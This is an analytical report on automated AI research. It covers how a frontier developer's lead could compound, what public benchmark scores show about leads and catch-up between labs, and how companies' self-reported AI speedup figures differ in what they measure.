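In *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed scenario of automated AI research, the leading company is "OpenBrain" and its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain wants AI that speeds up AI research, and its progress accelerates as it automates more of the work. Whether the lag is measured in calendar months or baseline months (months of progress at the pre-automation pace) makes little difference at first, but a large difference once research has sped up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a progress multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for one vastly better than the best human, and 2,000 for AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. At 25x, a competitor 3 to 9 calendar months behind would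 need roughly six to nineteen years to catch up at the baseline pace, while one 3 to 9 baseline months behind would trail by only four to eleven days.

The multipliers are judgement calls. The forecast estimates that getting from the first of these milestones to the second would take 19 years of human-only software research, with an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years. The scenario is better evidence of how a lead could compound than of how large it will be.

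In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) link the size of a developer's lead to the kind of feedback loop driving AI progress. AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. Software has the shortest delay, about three months to train a new model, while new chip factories take years. If software alone drives the acceleration, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms progresses fastest and might pull very far ahead. If progress also needs better or more chips, it depends on firms in several countries, and power spreads more widely.

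They estimate that, ignoring obstacles such as regulation, AI that improves only software has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration. The chance rises to about 75 percent once AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90 percent once it builds the chips as well. So they think the software feedback loop, which most favours a lone leader, is also the most likely to be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

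A software acceleration may also stop early. In one of their scenarios, it slows after a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is about three years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. If that increase took six months and nothing leaked, the leader would gain 36 baseline months while a rival at 1x gained six, and would end up 30 ahead. If both then ran at 1x and the rival began to copy with *T* = 6, the lead would fall to 11 baseline months after half a year and to 4 after a year. A large lead can therefore be temporary if the leader's acceleration stops, though it could still matter a good deal during that year.

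The time followers have to catch up also depends on how long training runs take. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a developer whose first training run takes two months and whose later runs each take a fixed fraction *k* of the time of the one before. The total time for any number of runs is then at most 2/(1 − *k*) months. With *k* = 0.9 the limit is 20 months, and with *k* = 0.75 it is 8. Rivals that need six months to copy most of what the leader knows could keep up reasonably well in the first case, but in the second the runs would be nearly over before they had absorbed the leader's early discoveries. Eth and Davidson claim only that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, not that runs will shorten in this way.

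Another Forethought proposal is that companies avoid building systems that would accelerate software progress "across the entire field of research" beyond some multiple, such as five, without proper precautions. The other Forethought proposals count only one lab's progress. Whether a system crosses the field-wide threshold depends heavily on diffusion. If one company reached 10x and four others stayed at 1x, the mean speedup would be only 2.8, although the best score would be rising at ten times its old rate. A company could take progress across "the entire field" to mean either the mean speedup or the rise in the best score.

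### Whether a lead can feed itself

All of this arithmetic takes the developers' speeds as given. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what would happen to the speed itself. Their question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating if researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. For that, the feedback loop has to outweigh any growing difficulty in finding new improvements. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three responses:

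$$a \times b \times c > 1$$

Here *a* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, *b* is the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more capability, and *c* is the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put *a* at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI and put *c* at 6.5, based on how ECI scores relate to training compute. So *b* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

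They have almost no direct evidence on *b*. As a rough check, they combine the 16-point ECI gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 with a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported, and get about 9 percent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on uncertain estimates of software progress and growth in research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold software progress a year, but also list a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If software progressed tenfold a year and research inputs still tripled, *a* would be about 2.1 and the required return would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. Faster growth in inputs would raise the required return, and OpenAI has reported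 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

A developer can run at 2x without meeting this condition. Its speed would then fall if its staff and computing power stopped growing, and rivals that kept expanding could catch up. If it does meet the condition, its speed keeps rising without more inputs, and its lead over a rival moving at a steady pace grows faster every month. A speedup threshold measures only the current multiple, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

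The model has one stock of algorithmic knowledge and no separate developers, so its "spillovers" run from past ideas to new ones rather than between companies. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless combine field-wide estimates of *a* and *c* with productivity reports from Anthropic. If Anthropic takes many of its ideas from elsewhere, its own AI drives less of its progress than the condition implies, and if its ideas leak, part of the feedback benefits its rivals.

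They do discuss leads outside the equations, warning that small differences in technical skill between firms could become large differences in capability and power. The example of two developers three months apart on the same path shows that this kind of gap could grow even between equally skilled firms. Revenue could also widen a lead, since the model's economic loop can describe a single firm whose better models earn money that pays for more chips. A rival that copies the firm's techniques doesn't also get its customers.

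RAND models competing blocs with a similar loop of capability, deployment and reinvestment. It uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the point at which an early lead keeps widening and followers can no longer catch up through policy or competition, and it treats leads below that point as temporary.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power affects how large a lead can become and who holds it. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 4 with no extra computing power gives a research speedup of about 2.1. A rival with no uplift from AI could match that speedup by increasing its computing power by a factor of about 5.4. Both developers would then meet a threshold for observed speedup, but only the first would meet one for speedup attributable to AI.

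Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that such bottlenecks could reduce the returns to AI research labour by a factor of about three, enough to stop software progress from accelerating by itself. Eth and Davidson first guess that each doubling of research effort yields one to four doublings of software capability, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. Progress accelerates only if the number is above 1, so their range leaves open whether it would. In response to the objection that limited compute would hold back research, they argue that AI could design better experiments and run smaller ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

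A little direct evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, well before the returns to human labour did. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they can't establish how the largest companies' systems would behave. FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, also thinks the scenario may underestimate how much slow real-world experiments and missing context would hold back automated research.

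A lack of computing power can also limit what a follower gains from copying. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few techniques that help mainly at large scale. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues set out, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If the leader has 100 units of each, its capability is 10,000. A follower with 50 units of compute that instantly copied every algorithm would reach only 2,500, compared with 5,000 if the algorithms worked equally well at every scale.

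### Followers that use the leader's models

A rival can also use the leader's AI for its own research. Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower, which has spent far less on research, then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead. He asks whether OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

Unlike an imitator, this follower has an AI-attributable speedup, because AI is doing its research, even though another company built the AI. It could therefore meet a threshold for AI-attributable speedup. The leader's obvious defence is to keep its best models internal. If research speed depended only on the model in use and doubled every six months, rivals that got each model six months after the leader would do research at half the leader's speed.

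AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on the same dependence when it argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. In the copying model, the follower's speed does eventually fall to the leader's. With *T* = 6 and *s* = 1, slowing the leader from 2x to 1.5x eventually slows the follower to 1.5x too, but it also halves the leader's margin from six baseline months to three, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow down and rely on a lead at the same time.

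One of the group's options would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. The group expects companies would then often release a model publicly before using it in their own research. If the terms of use allowed it, a follower could do its research with the same model as the leader, and the leader would lose its advantage in tools. Another option would require each company to reserve a share of its computing power, perhaps 25 percent, for safety research that it must publish. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would pay for all of the research but have to share the results with its competitors, which would shorten *T*.

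## What public records show about leads and diffusion

Public benchmark scores give some idea of how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI's index covers well over a hundred models released since the start of 2023. The scores and release dates together show who was ahead, by how much and for how long.

### How long one developer stays in front

Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that 17 models had held the top ECI score since OpenAI's GPT-4 lost it in February 2024. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. None of its successors led for 100 days, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

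A model stays on top for seven weeks, but a developer can lead for longer because developers often beat their own models. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, 17 models took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The other eight times, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. From then until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the best public score on 596 of 635 days. Google DeepMind held it on the other 39, in two spells of 16 and 23 days.

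A leading-developer rule based on these scores would therefore have applied to OpenAI for nearly all of that period. It would also have applied to Google DeepMind for two or three weeks at a time, which is too short for a company to improve its security much.

Some of the changes in the lead are also too small to trust. Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while the 90 percent interval around each score is about six points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader and says several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. It also recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. In its May 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of everything released before it, which would have given Google another two weeks in the lead. In the September scores, the same model is 1.6 points behind an OpenAI model released two weeks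 earlier. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between companies by November 2026, but the extra three could come from new models or from recalculated scores.

### How far behind the others are

The September scores also give a lag for each developer. For each company's best public model at that time, the table below shows how long before its release the best score from any developer had passed the same level.

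| Developer | Best public model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Points behind Fable 5 | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 0.8 | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 months |
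| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 months |

Two companies were close together at the top. Six more were about four to six months behind them, with scores within about two points of each other. The order within the six means little. Kimi K3's score could plausibly be between 154.7 and 159.7, which would put its lag between about three and seven months even if the leaders' scores were exact.

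AI companies don't always keep up with the frontier. The French developer Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026 with a score that the frontier had passed 16 months earlier.

Researchers have studied open-weight models most closely. Anyone can download and run these models, so the best of them shows what is available to everyone, including other developers. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch measured the lag between the best open model available and the latest date on which the overall leader wasn't significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5 percent of the statistical resamples. If the open model's score has to be higher outright,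 the lag is six months. That stricter figure better fits the average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

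The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also warns that the narrowing doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

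Later results come from different tests than AISI's, so they don't show whether the gap has kept closing or has widened. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking skills, and in September it reported a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and puts GLM-5.2 level with an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The method in the table above, which uses the ECI, puts the same model 6.9 months behind.

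Epoch AI reported that Chinese developers have lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The comparison seems to run to about the end of 2025, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. The lags in the table for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all shorter than seven months, but a lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows daily until the next one. Moonshot's gap to the best model narrowed from 6.9 points in July 2025 to 5.2 a year later, while DeepSeek's widened from 3 points when it released R1 in January 2025 to 7.3 in August 2026.

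### Whether the frontier sped up again in 2026

The best public ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The increase coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

There is little sign of a further acceleration in the first half of 2026. The record rose at 12.6 points a year between December 2024 and December 2025, and at 15 points a year from then until June 2026. This apparent modest speedup depends heavily on the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record in December 2025. If its true score were one point higher, the two rates would be 13.6 and 13, with no speedup. The record didn't change over the summer. At the end of August, Fable 5 still held it with 162.5,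 while Epoch AI's trend line had reached 165. The Institute for Progress (IFP) likewise concluded that Epoch AI's data showed no recent speedup as of August.

The record may have risen faster in the autumn. Globaia puts it at 174 in November. Epoch AI's trend would have put it at 168 in the middle of that month, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record is at the very top of that range. Taken at face value, the record rose 11.5 points in about five months, nearly twice the usual pace. But Globaia has GPT-4 starting at 122, while Epoch AI's September scores have it at 126.2, so the two sources may not use quite the same scale. One high score after a flat summer could also just reflect when companies chose to release their models.

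Even the acceleration of 2024 appears in just three of the four measures Epoch AI examined in April 2026. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The index may differ because developers haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

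In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of whether one developer had sped up while the frontier had not. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the public ECI. He thinks the jump was most likely a fluke, a catch-up by a company that had been lagging, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute.

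The public scores show the same pattern a little later. Anthropic's best score rose at 10.9 points a year from February to November 2025 and at 23.2 points a year from November 2025 to June 2026, a speedup of 2.1 over its own earlier rate. The rate for the whole frontier rose from 13.9 to 17.5 points a year over the same two periods, a speedup of 1.26. At the start of the second period, Anthropic's best model was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier, so a good part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

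Anthropic's speedup of 2.1 also depends heavily on Fable 5. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's speedup falls to 1.4, while the frontier's speedup hardly changes.

### Why release dates mislead

All these leads and lags are measured from the day a model became public, but developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time. If one company releases a model a month after finishing it and another waits four months to release an equally good one, the public record will show a three-month lead even if both models were finished on the same day.

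A change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can also look like a change in research speed. Suppose a developer improves by a steady 14 points a year and finishes two models a year apart. If it holds the first for four months and the second for one, the releases come nine months apart, and the public record shows 18.7 points a year, an apparent speedup of 1.33 times with no change in the research. A developer that starts holding models for longer will seem to slow down, even if its research is speeding up.

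OpenAI's o3 illustrates how leaving out unreleased models may change a ranking. Epoch AI lists the model as published in December 2024 but released in April 2025. Google DeepMind took the lead for the first time between those dates and lost it the day o3 was released. OpenAI may have improved the model in those four months, but a ranking that included unreleased models might never have put Google first.

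Anthropic's models raise the same problem in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. The effects were visible outside the company in June, when 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model. Todd mentions an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview's ECI score, which would have put Anthropic ahead of every public model in early April, two months before Fable 5 did so. But that estimate converts a score from Anthropic's own index, and Todd had heard that it was slightly too high.

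Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, wasn't open to independent testing because Anthropic didn't release it publicly, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The Decoder reports that Fable 5, the public version, shares a base model with Mythos 5 but has extra filters for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a filter trips, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened on about 8 percent of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the model. A public score for Fable 5 can therefore partly reflect a weaker model's answers, depending on how the tester handles those cases.

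### How techniques and tools spread

Publication is the most obvious way for methods to spread, but followers can reproduce a method without it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained it. DeepSeek reproduced the idea within 130 days, when it released its own reasoning model, R1. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, above o1-preview's 135.8 but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which had come out in December. DeepSeek didn't pass o1's score until September 2025, more than nine months after o1's release.

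That was still faster than before. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses WeirdML, found that open models had needed more than a year to replicate GPT-4.

DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, published R1's weights and a report on its method. Alibaba released a model with nearly the same score 98 days later, somewhat faster than the 130 days DeepSeek had needed without a published method. Two cases are too few to show how much publication helps.

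Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Until April 2026, Meta's best model on the ECI was Llama 4 Maverick, which by then was almost 19 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, cut the lag to 4.6 months. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so the new staff don't account for all of the improvement. Measured by its best models, Meta progressed more than three times as fast as in the preceding interval, and this can be explained without assuming that AI sped up its research.

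DeepSeek showed how well distillation (training on another model's outputs) can work when it trained small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model. Distilling a rival's model is controversial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, most of them by MiniMax. Anthropic is an interested party, and its count doesn't show how much the companies learned. If the accusation is right, copying outputs on a large scale wasn't enough to keep MiniMax near the frontier. In June 2026 its best model was 14 points behind the leader, at a level the frontier had passed almost ten months earlier.

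Theft can give a rival a finished model or the means of making one. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Information about this training infrastructure could help a rival with every model it builds, whereas stolen weights would immediately give it one finished model. IFP wants the US government to develop security guidelines to prevent the theft of weights.

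A developer can also sell its tools directly to rivals, and can later withdraw them. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. We can't tell from this case how much faster OpenAI's research went with Claude. A company that loses access can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, though on the figures above it would be roughly four to seven months behind.

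### Whether research speed spreads too

Almost all of this evidence is about how long it takes a second company to match what the first company's finished model could do. The ability to do research faster may spread more slowly, or hardly at all.

Reasoning models are the best precedent for a change of pace that spread. Within five and a half months of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. The frontier's pace nearly doubled in 2024, yet open-weight models were only about a month further behind in 2026 than in the years before, so they must have sped up too.

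But OpenAI had put the new technique on sale, so anyone could see that a model did better when it worked through a problem at length, and could try to reproduce that. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research doesn't have to show anyone how. The gain may come from an unreleased model, from internal tools built around it, or from years of records of past experiments, and competitors may see only that the next model is good. IFP warns that automating research inside a leading company could widen the gap between the models it uses internally and those it releases. The coding agents on sale would then fall further behind the ones doing the leader's research.

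The measured lags can't show how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. In the diffusion formula, a steady lag of four months fits a follower that does its own research at half the leader's speed and takes eight months to absorb most of what the leader knows. It also fits a follower that does its own research at a fifth of the leader's speed and takes five months to absorb that knowledge. The second follower would slow down much more if the leader became secretive.

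A speedup also takes months to show up clearly in public scores. Suppose one developer doubled its pace from 14 ECI points a year to 28. After six months it would be seven points above its old path, only slightly more than the width of the 90 percent interval around Fable 5's score. A single release would therefore take about half a year to stand out clearly, and longer if the company held the model back. If the methods behind the speedup spread in four months, as the idea behind o1 did, rivals would already be accelerating by then, and outsiders would have trouble telling who had started it. If the methods stayed inside the company, its lead would have been growing for half a year before public scores clearly showed it.

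## How developers measure their own speedup, and why the figures cannot yet be averaged

A developer can notice a change in its own research long before it appears in public scores, because it has the logs of its coding tools, test results from unfinished models, and staff it can ask. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released figures on how much AI contributes to their work. But a frontier-average rule needs one research speedup from each company, and hardly any of these figures are speedups.

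| Developer | Quantity | Method | Latest value | Date | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Code merged per contributor | Count, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much | Second quarter of 2026 | METR saw code data |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Company count | Over 80% | May 2026 | Company's own figure |
| Anthropic | Share of research work that Claude "leads" | Ratings of tasks, made with Claude models | 26% | August 2026 | Company's own figure |
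| Anthropic | Staff productivity | Informal polls | About 12 times | October 2026 | METR called it very weak evidence |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish alone | Estimate from tasks that researchers delegate | 46% | October 2026 | Company's own figure |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents | Value at public prices | $2,400 | October 2026 | Company's own figure |
| OpenAI | What staff would give up to keep agents | Hypothetical survey question | 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount | Published November 2026 | Company's own figure |
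| Google | Share of new code written by AI | Company statement | 75% or more | 2026 | Company's own figure |

### Code, delegated work and agent hours

The only figure all three companies give is the share of new code that AI writes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that each company puts it at 75 percent or more. Anthropic's figure of over 80 percent comes from its June post *When AI builds itself*. Google's share seems to have risen quickly, since Chan and colleagues cited 50 percent earlier in the year.

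A share like this is compatible with almost any change in output. If people still write as much code by hand as before, and AI's additions make up 80 percent of the total, output has risen fivefold. If AI has only replaced code that people would have written anyway, output hasn't risen.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. The company rates its research work on Epoch AI's scale of how much of a task AI does. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. According to Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development, the share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Bodkin et al. add that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work.

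 Bodkin and colleagues also point out that a person can supervise and approve such work without understanding it.

The index does not determine a speedup either, because its published percentages fit more than one. Suppose the percentages describe how staff used to divide their time, and the work that Claude leads now takes them no time. If nothing else got faster, staff would work 1.35 times as fast. If the other work on which Claude collaborates, about 64 percent of the total, also went twice as fast, they would work 2.4 times as fast.

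In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the company's research organisation's use of coding agents at 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By October the figure was 5.7, up from 0.5 in May. The September and October figures are not directly comparable, because Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives the 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. On a five-day week, that would be about 8 per working day.

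Usage grows much faster than measures closer to research output. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, while code per contributor rose only several-fold from its level before 2025. The value of the median researcher's daily usage rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Switching to a more expensive model or running more agents on unimportant work can account for part of such a rise.

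OpenAI warns that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

### From activity to research speed

Kwa shows that even a good count of code can be converted into a speedup only under further assumptions. His conversion of eight times the code into a research speedup of 1.77 assumes that a line of code is worth what it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, with a middle estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become longer by that middle estimate, the eightfold rise is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa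 also allows for AI helping less with the most important code and gets an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08, which Greenblatt's formula converts into a speedup of only 1.4 to 1.5.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. His own central estimate of uplift is about 2.5, which would mean a speedup of about 1.65.

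The same eightfold rise could also come from very different working days. In one version of Kwa's model, researchers code 23 times as fast but spend only 17 percent of their time coding, because other work has become the bottleneck. In another, they code 4.2 times as fast and do little else. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. Two companies could therefore report coding speedups of 23 and 4.2 even though AI had helped their research about equally.

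Success rates on real tasks are a more relevant measure. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Whether this saves time depends on how long researchers spend explaining tasks and checking results. Suppose a researcher spends 45 minutes explaining a three-hour task and checking the result, then does the work by hand if the agent fails. At October's 46 percent success rate, the task takes 2.37 hours on average, so the researcher works 1.27 times as fast. At March's 23 percent, it would take slightly longer than without the agent. If explaining and checking took 90 minutes, the researcher would lose a little time even at October's rate. The true gain could well be larger than in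 this example, because researchers can salvage part of a failed attempt and do other things while an agent runs. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If they delegated three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be about 66 percent, without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise it measured.

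Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. His criticism concerns forecasts of AI capabilities, but it also raises a problem for averaging companies' speedup figures. A company that measured its speedup with benchmarks might report a higher figure than one that used its own work logs, even if their research had sped up equally.

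OpenAI's closest figure to a research speedup has received less attention. iXBT reports that on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the frontier models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of the two rates is 1.17, but this isn't OpenAI's speedup, because the rates come from different versions of the index and from overlapping periods. To calculate the speedup, OpenAI would have to publish its own earlier rate on its own index.

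### Asking the staff

Staff can consider things that logs don't record, such as whether the extra code was worth writing, but they judge their own productivity badly. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, most of whom did not work for frontier developers, between February and April 2026 to see how much the wording of the question mattered. Their median estimates of how much more value they produced with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, while their median estimate of how much faster they worked was 3 times. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project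 hardly needs one.

If these people had all done AI research in one laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power, Greenblatt's formula would give the laboratory a speedup of 1.2 based on the lowest answer about value and 1.8 based on the answer about speed. If a regulator averaged a speed survey from one company with a value survey from another, the result would partly reflect the difference between the questions.

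The very high answers are also suspect. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

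The results of Anthropic's staff polls rose from a median of 4 in March 2026 to about 12 in October. The Indian Express notes that the October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The models improved over that time, but nobody can tell from the polls how much of the increase came from better tools and how much from enthusiasm or a change in who answered.

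OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. METR had asked its respondents a similar question about their own salaries, and concluded that employees are poorly placed to answer because most of the value goes to their employer. Asking about a team's resources partly avoids this problem.

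Greenblatt's formula can convert these answers into rough speedups. A team that loses 30 percent of its computing power would work at 85 percent of its former speed, so agents that exactly offset the loss provide a speedup of 1.17. The other answer implies a speedup of 1.32, if losing 40 percent of the staff means losing 40 percent of the research work. Both are far below the 3.9 that an uplift of 12 would give. Both may be too low, since a team without the latest agents could perhaps fall back on older ones. But the staff-based figure may be too high, because a smaller team could drop its least useful projects and lose less than 40 percent of its work.

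In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement uses almost the same comparison, so the result should help the company decide whether it has reached that level. But the poll shows only which option researchers preferred, not how large the advantage was.

A badly designed survey can mislead a company even about its own position. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The survey's central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, points out that the lowest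 available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

Five of the 16 first chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also thought the survey's framing might have influenced participants, because its table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

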